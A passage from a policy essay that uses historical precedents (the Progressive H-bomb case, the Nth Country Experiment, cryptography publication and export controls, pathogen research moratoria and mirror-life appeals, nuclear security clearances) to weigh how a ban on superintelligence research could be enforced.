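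The government argued that even facts from public sources could become secret once someone combined them in a dangerous way. It did not argue that Morland had seen secret documents. Morland and his editor replied that the information was already available and that citizens needed it to debate nuclear policy.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed parts while the case continued. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get the weapon sooner. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb at the time, some 26 years after the first American test. His deciding reason was a "disparity of risk", since nobody could undo a nuclear war,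 whereas a court could later correct a mistaken restriction on the press.

The order restrained the magazine but not other people who could work out the same information. While it was in force, the newspaper *Press Connection* published a letter containing essentially the same information. The government dropped the suit, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979. The magazine published the article that November (Parker 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

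So the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not expressly discuss the doctrine. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found it unclear whether Congress had meant the Act to stop publication or only espionage.

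A ban on AI research would raise the same question. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect American courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 the government could cite the damage nuclear weapons had already done, but for superintelligence it would have only forecasts. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. Immediacy may be the hardest part to prove, because algorithmic progress comes from many papers, each describing a way to save some compute, and the government would have to show that the particular paper before the court was the dangerous one.

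### What three physicists could work out

Fifteen years before the Progressive case, the government tested how much protection it gained by keeping bomb designs secret. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recently finished their doctorates, and none had worked on weapons. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb.

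According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, the physicists could read anything in the open literature and use computers for unclassified calculations, but had to avoid all secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through facial expressions. They still needed security clearances, because whatever they designed would be born secret.

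The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. Dobson and Pipkorn had chosen the harder of the two basic designs used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Dobson and Selden did not know whether the finished design would work until after their last briefing at Livermore, when a veteran weapons designer told them it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

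Making the plutonium would have been much harder than designing the weapon. The project's report estimated that the production plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton invited State Department colleagues to hear the results and told them that these had fairly serious implications for arms control. If a country can work out the design itself, other governments have to control the equipment and materials instead.

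Secrecy could still have been useful despite the experiment's result. The three physicists ranked in the top quarter of American doctoral graduates in their field, and the laboratory doubted that just any three could have done the same. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published physics to draw on. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one, so Warren may well have been right that Morland's article would save another country time.

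### Scarce materials did most of the work

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group is known to have one. If three newcomers could produce a workable bomb design in three years, secrecy about design cannot explain much of this limited spread. The National Security Archive considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier. As early as March 1946, a State Department report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium. Wellerstein notes that the proposal explicitly relied on control of materials rather than secrecy.

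If a country works on a bomb's design and produces the material at the same time, it has a bomb when the slower of the two tasks is finished. Keeping the design secret therefore delays the bomb only if the design then takes longer than the material. The Soviet Union, which had help from spies, started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Pais retells a colleague's account in which the project's director showed Stalin the plutonium for that bomb and explained that there was no more. By then the Soviet scientists were limited by material, not ideas. Secrets about how to make the material, such as the withheld carbon measurement and the abandoned centrifuge research, instead lengthen the time needed to produce it.

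Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. In those terms, *M* is the time needed to assemble enough chips and run the training. While a cap on computing power is effective, a violator who steals a better algorithm still needs the chips. Once the forbidden system can be trained on ordinary computers, *M* is close to zero and the delay depends almost entirely on *D*. Secrecy then matters more than it did for the bomb, since every year it adds to *D* is a year of delay. It is also more fragile, because a single leak can end the delay immediately. The group of possible violators grows too, from countries that can build reactors to anyone with a few computers and the algorithm.

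### What a defender of secrecy can reply

A defender of secrecy can answer that a ban only needs delay, as long as researchers use the time to learn how to control superintelligence. Warren similarly wrote that sometimes "time itself may be very important". Secrecy can also hide failures. A covert project that doesn't know which ideas others have tried and abandoned must use its own time and compute to test them, much as German physicists lost years on heavy water. Magic's engineers have this kind of knowledge, because they found that many improvements to tiny models did nothing for large ones.

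It is not necessarily too late to keep important AI research secret. By 1940 the discovery of fission and most of the basic physics were public, but Breit's committee still withheld important results. AI is in a similar position, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that AI companies increasingly leave their algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons.

The defender can also point to *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues, and that no document fully conveys. James Frank, who edited the Livermore report, said that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts about a bomb, and that real understanding is much harder to pass on. Training a large AI model also takes tacit knowledge, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together for months.

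Falling compute requirements weaken this reply. A run on sixteen chips needs little of that skill, and a leaked training program contains much of the rest as code a computer can run. Beginners could also learn by trial and error. The Livermore project ran for nearly three years without a real test of its design, whereas someone with sixteen H100s could complete about fifty training runs of 10^22 FLOP in a year.

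## Cryptography: the attempt to restrict published mathematics

Cryptography, the mathematics of scrambling messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, is the closest precedent for restricting AI algorithms after compute limits stop working. A new encryption method works on any computer as soon as someone types it in, whereas a bomb design is useless without plutonium. From the late 1970s the US government tried several ways to control what private researchers published about cryptography, but by 2000 it had abandoned most of them.

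Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had always needed to agree on a secret key first. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. This became known as public-key cryptography and now protects much of the traffic on the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, suddenly had competitors who published their work.

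### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting several important cryptography papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

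Hellman thought he might face about five years in prison. Stanford's lawyer told him that applying the law to research was unconstitutional, but that only a court could settle the matter, according to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*. The symposium went ahead. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers, to make sure the universities would back them in court, and the government did nothing.

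The government did have one law it could use against private inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head believes disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who deliberately disobeys risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

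Inventors may appeal and claim compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Most orders cover the government's own secrets. Of the 243 issued in fiscal 1979, 200 concerned applications that already bore classification markings. The Act is still in use, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* reports 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024.

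In April 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders against two private inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. The other was a cheap telephone and radio scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners. Davida learned of his order by telephone while several students listened in his office. He had to name everyone who had received his technical report, although the department's secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked.

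Newspapers took up Davida's case, and the Patent Office lifted his order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later described the Davida order as a well-meant attempt to maintain a limit that research had already passed. He had approved the Nicolai order himself when his staff could not agree, and he said the publicity had helped market the scrambler. From then on, a board of senior NSA staff had to approve any request for an order.

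Inman also pointed out that Davida would not have received an order if he had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. The same gap would make the Act nearly useless against AI research. Someone who finds a better training method usually posts a paper or keeps the method as a trade secret, so the Patent Office doesn't see it first.

### Voluntary review before publication

Inman told the journal *Science* that he would like powers similar to those the government had over nuclear information, which is secret from the moment it is created. He got much less. In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security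 clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

It recommended a voluntary trial instead. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each one promptly and explain any proposed cuts or delays as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result. Davida, a member, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

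By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It objected to two, and in both cases everyone was satisfied with the outcome. Wallerstein attributes this record to unusual conditions. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as the researchers did, and few papers worried it.

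The review's end is less well documented than its beginning, but its weaknesses were obvious. Participation was voluntary, and authors circulated manuscripts to colleagues and journals while the NSA was still reading them. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and expected the danger to grow as companies drew more people into the field. Once cryptography became an industry, the small circle of colleagues that had made the review work no longer existed. AI research outgrew any such circle long ago, and tens of thousands of people now work on it. Any pre-publication review of AI papers would have to be compulsory and would need far more expert readers than the NSA did.

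### Munitions on a floppy disk

The export rules lasted longer. The State Department's list of munitions included cryptographic devices and related technical data, so anyone sending either abroad needed a licence. In fiscal 1979 American companies exported only $1.8 million worth of such devices, and few people outside the field cared about the rules. By the early 1990s ordinary software needed encryption, and the rules applied to that software too.

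In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave anyone strong encryption for email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which Americans could export freely. In 1994 the State Department had likewise allowed people to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

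Companies objected because the government generally let them export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France broke one in eight days by trying the possibilities on a network of ordinary workstations. Like a compute cap, the fixed limit became outdated as computers improved. American companies had to sell products with weak encryption abroad, while foreign rivals could offer strong encryption.

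Commercial pressure took time to change the rules. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the House Intelligence Committee unanimously deleted a proposal to loosen them after the NSA lobbied heavily. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, arguing that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A federal judge, who had already ruled that source code is a form of speech, agreed the following year. An appeals panel upheld her decision in 1999, but the court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case.

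They never did. In January 2000 the government rewrote its rules to let companies sell most encryption products abroad after a single technical review, and to let people post public source code online if they notified the authorities. As in the Progressive case, the government gave way before the Supreme Court could decide how far it may restrict technical information.

### How long a secret idea stays secret

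British intelligence had discovered public-key cryptography years before Diffie and Hellman. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, proved in a secret paper that encryption without a shared key was possible, though he had no practical method. Cocks (1973) supplied one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*.

The method fits on a page. The receiver picks two prime numbers, such as 5 and 7, and reveals only their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, which is 18. The receiver, who knows the two primes, can work out that the exponent 11 reverses the process. Dividing 18 to the 11th power by 35 leaves a remainder of 2. With primes hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees only the product has no known practical way to find the reversing exponent on an ordinary computer.

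In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised essentially the same scheme, now called RSA. Schneier adds in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that in 1974 Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ found a method much like Diffie and Hellman's. The academics knew nothing of this work, which GCHQ did not disclose until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

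| Idea | Secret discovery | Open discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 to 7 years |
| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | under 4 years |
| A method for agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

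GCHQ kept its papers secret for 27 years, but outsiders found the same ideas within seven years, and after about four on average. If they are equally likely to find an idea in any year, at a rate of *k* a year, the chance that it stays secret for *t* years is e^(−*kt*), and the average time to discovery is 1/*k*. With an average of four years, an idea has an 8 per cent chance of staying secret for ten.

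The rate depends on how many people are looking, and very few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. If the rate is proportional to the number of people looking, ten times as many would have cut the average wait to about five months. A research ban that stopped nine-tenths of the academics then in the field would have raised the average wait to forty years, and a secret would have had a 78 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Hiding results doesn't reduce the number of people looking, so a ban on AI research would need to stop the research as well as its publication.

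Three related discoveries are a small sample, and one biased towards short gaps, because the public rarely hears of secret ideas that nobody rediscovers. In 1980 the NSA still held secrecy orders on six inventions from the 1930s, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had matched them. The gap was longer for differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique. IBM's cryptographers discovered it in 1974 and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish it until around 1990.

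Secrecy also slowed the people who kept the secret. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method because so few people knew about the problem. After Diffie and Hellman described it publicly, the MIT group solved it in about a year. The same isolation would slow a covert AI project.

AI companies are now restricting cryptographic discoveries too. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption currently in use. They made their discoveries separately, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how far apart the discoveries were. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies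 to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed the request when the story appeared.

The academics the NSA faced in 1977 wanted to publish, but the two companies it dealt with in 2026 agreed that publication would be dangerous. This time the agency apparently needed no court order. Still, the companies do not seem to expect the secret to last. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both will replace their own vulnerable encryption by mid-2027. For encryption, secrecy only has to last until people have installed the replacement, which already exists, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have no foreseeable end.

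### Why the controls failed, and what fear would change

Federal agencies never agreed about cryptography. In 1977 NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, that a presidential directive gave them control over all cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they kept private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas. Inman rejected the advice, and it stayed unpublished until a congressional subcommittee released it in 1980. Most of this conflict would disappear if every agency believed that a discovery could kill everyone, though they could still disagree about which papers were dangerous.

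Foreign researchers would also be a smaller problem than they were for cryptography. American law could not stop a mathematician in Israel or Australia from publishing, so the controls mainly handicapped Americans. Governments that also feared superintelligence would restrict their own researchers, as the MIRI treaty requires. One unconvinced country with good universities could still undo much of the benefit.

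Constitutional protection would remain. Fear might make judges more willing to accept restrictions, as it did with the hydrogen bomb, but they would still ask how clearly the government had defined what it was forbidding. The Justice Department's lawyers thought compulsory review of cryptography papers might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards, but Article VIII of the MIRI draft is far from precise.

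The research that a ban restricts would also have public benefits. Encryption protects bank accounts as well as enemy messages, and by 1982 even defenders of secrecy had to consider that too much secrecy would leave American businesses open to sabotage. A National Academy of Sciences review that year concluded that "security through secrecy" would weaken American technology enough to harm national security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Similarly, an algorithm that makes superintelligence cheaper to train would probably make useful AI cheaper too. Governments that feared extinction would accept losing that benefit, but the companies and customers who lost it might not.

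Shared fear among governments would also do little to stop individuals who disagree with them. Zimmermann released PGP because he thought people needed protection from their own government, and he needed no laboratory or foreign sponsor. The NSA could tolerate this because it lost some intelligence as strong encryption spread but could carry on the rest of its work, whereas a single release of this kind might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

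## Pathogen research: moratoria, review boards and withheld methods

Biologists have several times asked for limits on their own work, whereas cryptographers resisted the government's attempts to control their papers. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and some bird flu research in 2012, each time for about a year or less. In 2024 a group of them asked colleagues never to create a new kind of bacterium. Biologists have so far complied, though they have had to give up almost nothing to do so.

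### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying this "recombinant" DNA might spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The committee had no power to enforce its request, but Berg later recalled that every laboratory complied.

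The pause lasted seven months. The committee had also called for an international meeting, held at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions. Most of the others preferred to let work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. They left a few experiments off-limits, chiefly copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing large volumes of bacteria that might make something harmful. The organisers' *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical application yet.

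In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines. Institutions that take NIH money must follow them as a condition of the grant, according to NIH (2026), which compares them with a proposed replacement. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in 1978 and again in 1980, mainly because years of work had harmed nobody. By the early 1980s most ordinary experiments no longer needed its approval. The technique had also become valuable, and Genentech, a company founded in 1976 to exploit it, sold shares to the public in October 1980.

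The first well-known breach came early in 1977, when a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing to copy the rat gene for insulin, a step towards making the valuable human hormone in bacteria. Its scientists used a biological tool that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved tool, and the public learned of the breach only months later. The breach was technical and apparently harmless, but competition had taken less than a year to strain rules that scientists had largely written themselves.

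### The bird flu papers

About half of the people known to have caught H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, have died, but the virus rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two laboratories modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both (Collins 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*).

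That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, advised withholding key details of both papers. Its reason, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, was that someone might use them to make and release the virus. But the board could only advise, and both teams had already finished their experiments. Fouchier had described his at a conference in September. The journals were prepared to cut the methods if the government could get them to researchers who needed them, for example to watch for similar changes in wild viruses, but no system for doing that existed.

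In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more contagious. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to give governments time to review it. The pause lasted until January 2013, when they declared it over in countries that had settled their rules for such research.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision (NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). Collins attributed the change to clearer manuscripts, advice from influenza experts, unpublished data on the disease and security information. The board still thought someone might misuse the papers, but decided that the new information had changed the balance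 of risk and benefit (CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*). The day before the board announced its new advice, the government launched a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reports that American approval alone was not enough for Fouchier to publish, because the Dutch government was conducting its own review. The Dutch government treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export that needed a licence, much as American officials had treated encryption software, and then granted the licence. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

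The six dissenters may have been right about the danger, but by then the result was finished and many people had seen it. A board that first reads a paper when a journal receives it can only choose between releasing the result and trying to contain it. This supports restricting research as well as publication, as the MIRI draft does. It also shows a practical gap in any plan to withhold methods, since somebody has to decide in advance who may still read them.

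### From a funding pause to a funding ban

American officials then turned from what scientists published to what the government paid for. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked privately funded scientists to pause as well, but could not require them to. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a panel in the health department began reviewing such proposals before NIH funded them. By early 2019 the panel had approved projects in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories.

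A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. In June NIH gave grant holders until the end of the month to say whether their projects complied (Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*).

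The new policy took 441 days instead of 120. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. Where such an outcome is only a possibility, a new independent board must review the project before an agency funds it. The rules work mainly through certification:

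- Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of those who answer no.
- A scientist whose project unexpectedly may meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.
- Violators can lose their current grants and up to five years of future ones, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the institution's.

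Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, which scientists could check but which left out anything new. The 2026 policy instead classifies research by its likely result, as Article VIII of the MIRI draft does, and has run into the problem that critics of Article VIII predicted. Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that agencies had paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, as saying that the policy could be too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

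Agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the policy under future changes and the flagged NIH projects as paused until the agency set its own requirements. By then, some of the scientists on those projects had been waiting about 17 months to learn whether their work was allowed.

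The policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new organisms on a computer, unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. Someone still has to make the organism in a laboratory, which gives authorities a second chance to intervene, whereas an AI algorithm needs no such step.

### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness. DNA twists in the same direction in every known organism, and proteins are built from left-handed parts. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a bacterium made entirely of mirror-image molecules would be "mirror life". Immune systems, predators and most medicines work on molecules of the natural handedness, so mirror bacteria might evade them and spread irreversibly (RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026)).

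On 12 December 2024, a group of biologists and other experts published a 299-page report on the danger of mirror life. They asked funders to commit to not supporting mirror-life research and scientists to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025). *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the group had worked towards mirror life themselves and had given it up. It adds that several American funders have since confirmed that they will not pay for attempts to create it.

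Governments have responded slowly to the risk from mirror organisms. By mid-2026 the World Health Organization and a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General had published explanations of the risk, and Britain had promised to work on it. An American and a Chinese non-governmental group had jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms (GCBR Organization Updates 2026). A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 denies them federal money. Huxiu reports that no government has yet outlawed the research and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it now.

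The appeal appears to have worked completely. No group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and experts think success would take another 10 to 30 years, according to BBC Science Focus. But the appeal faced little opposition. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019, but the field was small and had no products to sell.

The research that leads up to mirror life is a harder test of restraint. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises discussions on the subject, warned that other work might inadvertently make a mirror organism easier to create. Some mirror molecules could be useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly. A workshop at the National Academies discussed which technical milestones might need governance. Stopping at one of those milestones would require somebody to give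 up a career or a product, and it is not yet clear that anyone will.

### Whom grants and norms reach

A funding condition costs little to enforce because the government already reads the proposal, knows who the scientist is and funds the work, so it does not need inspectors in every laboratory. Suppose a laboratory receives *F* dollars a year in grants, would lose them for five years if caught doing forbidden work, and has a probability *p* of being caught. The rule deters forbidden work worth less than 5*pF* to the laboratory. With $2 million a year and a one-in-four chance of detection, that is $2.5 million, more than most academic papers are worth to their authors. If the whole university might lose its grants, *F* is far larger, and colleagues and administrators also have a reason to watch. The same threat gives the government leverage over privately funded work at such a university,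 which the 2026 policy requires the university to report.

A company with no federal grants has no federal funding to lose. A footnote in the policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, and warned that refusal may count against them if they later seek grants or contracts.

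The United States can apply its rules abroad through research funding, as it did in Rotterdam in 2011, but only while the funding continues. The 2026 policy forbids funding life sciences research in "countries of concern" such as China, which leaves the United States no grants there to threaten to withdraw. Grants and norms also don't stop a government that wants the forbidden result. The Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme while Western biologists debated safety at Asilomar.

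Professional norms affect some scientists whom grant conditions do not, because scientists also need colleagues, students and journals. A Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies lost his standing almost immediately, though the babies had already been born. Norms seem to hold best when scientists give up little. In the 1974 pause, biologists gave up seven months of work with a technique that had no products, and the mirror-life appeal involved giving up even less. The influenza researchers gave up more, because some had built their careers on the work they stopped, but they paused it for a year rather than renouncing it. They also had reason to fear that governments would impose something worse.

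Biologists agree more widely about the danger of mirror life than they did about the influenza experiments. That may explain part of the difference between these cases, so they do not prove that money was the cause.

### What carries over to AI

Companies pay for most frontier AI research and expect very large profits from it, so conditions on research grants would have little effect on them. Governments could refuse to buy AI services from a company that broke the rules, but a company that expected superintelligence to transform the economy would give up its government contracts to build it first. To restrain such a company, a state would need a statute with penalties that apply regardless of who funds the research.

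Norms have already failed once to restrain the AI industry. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company that July. Berg's committee had asked for a similar pause in 1974, but nobody then stood to lose a market by waiting.

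Grant conditions would be more useful against university research, which matters more as compute limits weaken because useful experiments often fit on clusters too small for inspectors to find. Many of the academics who could do such work depend on public money, and their universities depend on it even more. Grant conditions would therefore reach many laboratories that inspectors would miss, at little cost and before any criminal law was in place. They would not reach researchers who could afford their own chips or who left to work for a company.

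Norms might also help with a new AI paradigm that needs little compute, if researchers agreed not to pursue it while it was still speculative and had no investors. Biologists did roughly this with mirror life. But they could describe a mirror bacterium decades before anyone could make one, whereas AI researchers do not know which untested idea would lead to superintelligence. The first convincing evidence would probably be a working system, and by then its inventors would have a commercial reason to continue.

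## How states have controlled nuclear weapons scientists

Governments with nuclear weapons have rarely let their weapons scientists move to a company or another country, a choice open to a biologist who dislikes the terms of a grant. These governments have investigated their scientists, restricted their travel and housed them in guarded towns. Foreign governments have paid some weapons scientists to stay in their home countries and killed others. The MIRI treaty would require each state to keep track of its AI researchers, and the longest record of governments attempting something similar is their treatment of weapons scientists.

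### Clearances and the Oppenheimer hearing

Americans need a security clearance to see secret nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who would handle it. The Department of Energy still requires its highest clearance, called Q, for the most sensitive weapons work. Applicants list their past addresses, jobs, relatives, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and interview neighbours, colleagues and former spouses.

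The US government can refuse or withdraw a security clearance on suspicion, without proving an offence. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely question clearance decisions. Losing a clearance can end a scientist's weapons career because the government owns the secrets and pays for nearly all the jobs.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, lost his security clearance after a hearing in 1954. In November 1953 a former congressional aide had written to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, suspended his clearance, and a three-man board heard the case the following April and May. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, a false story he had told security officers in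 1943 about a Soviet approach, and his Communist friends and relatives, most of whom officials had known about when they cleared him. The FBI had tapped his telephone and listened to his conversations with his lawyers.

In 1954 a security board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. In December 2022 the Energy Secretary annulled the commission's decision because the process had been unfair.

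Losing his clearance cut Oppenheimer off from new secrets and from the committees that advised on nuclear policy. He still knew the secrets he had already learned, and he went on running a research institute in Princeton. If he had been a spy, the measure would have come about a decade too late. It also served as a warning to other scientists that giving unwelcome advice could end their careers.

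### Continuous checks

A clearance investigation mainly examines a person's past. For the people closest to the weapons, the Department of Energy adds annual reviews of their health and behaviour. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* covers anyone with access to large amounts of weapons-usable material, anyone who works on or transports nuclear explosives, and anyone who knows the weak points in how shipments are protected. Managers may add other positions, but they must first consider whether better locks or procedures would make that unnecessary.

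Supervisors, doctors, managers and security officials review each person every year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification*, staff must hold a Q clearance, take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and have used no hallucinogens in the past five years. Some must take a lie-detector test. Staff must also report their own medical treatment and any worrying behaviour by certified colleagues, such as repeated money troubles, deceit, hostility to authority or unusual stress. Officials must resolve any doubt against the individual.

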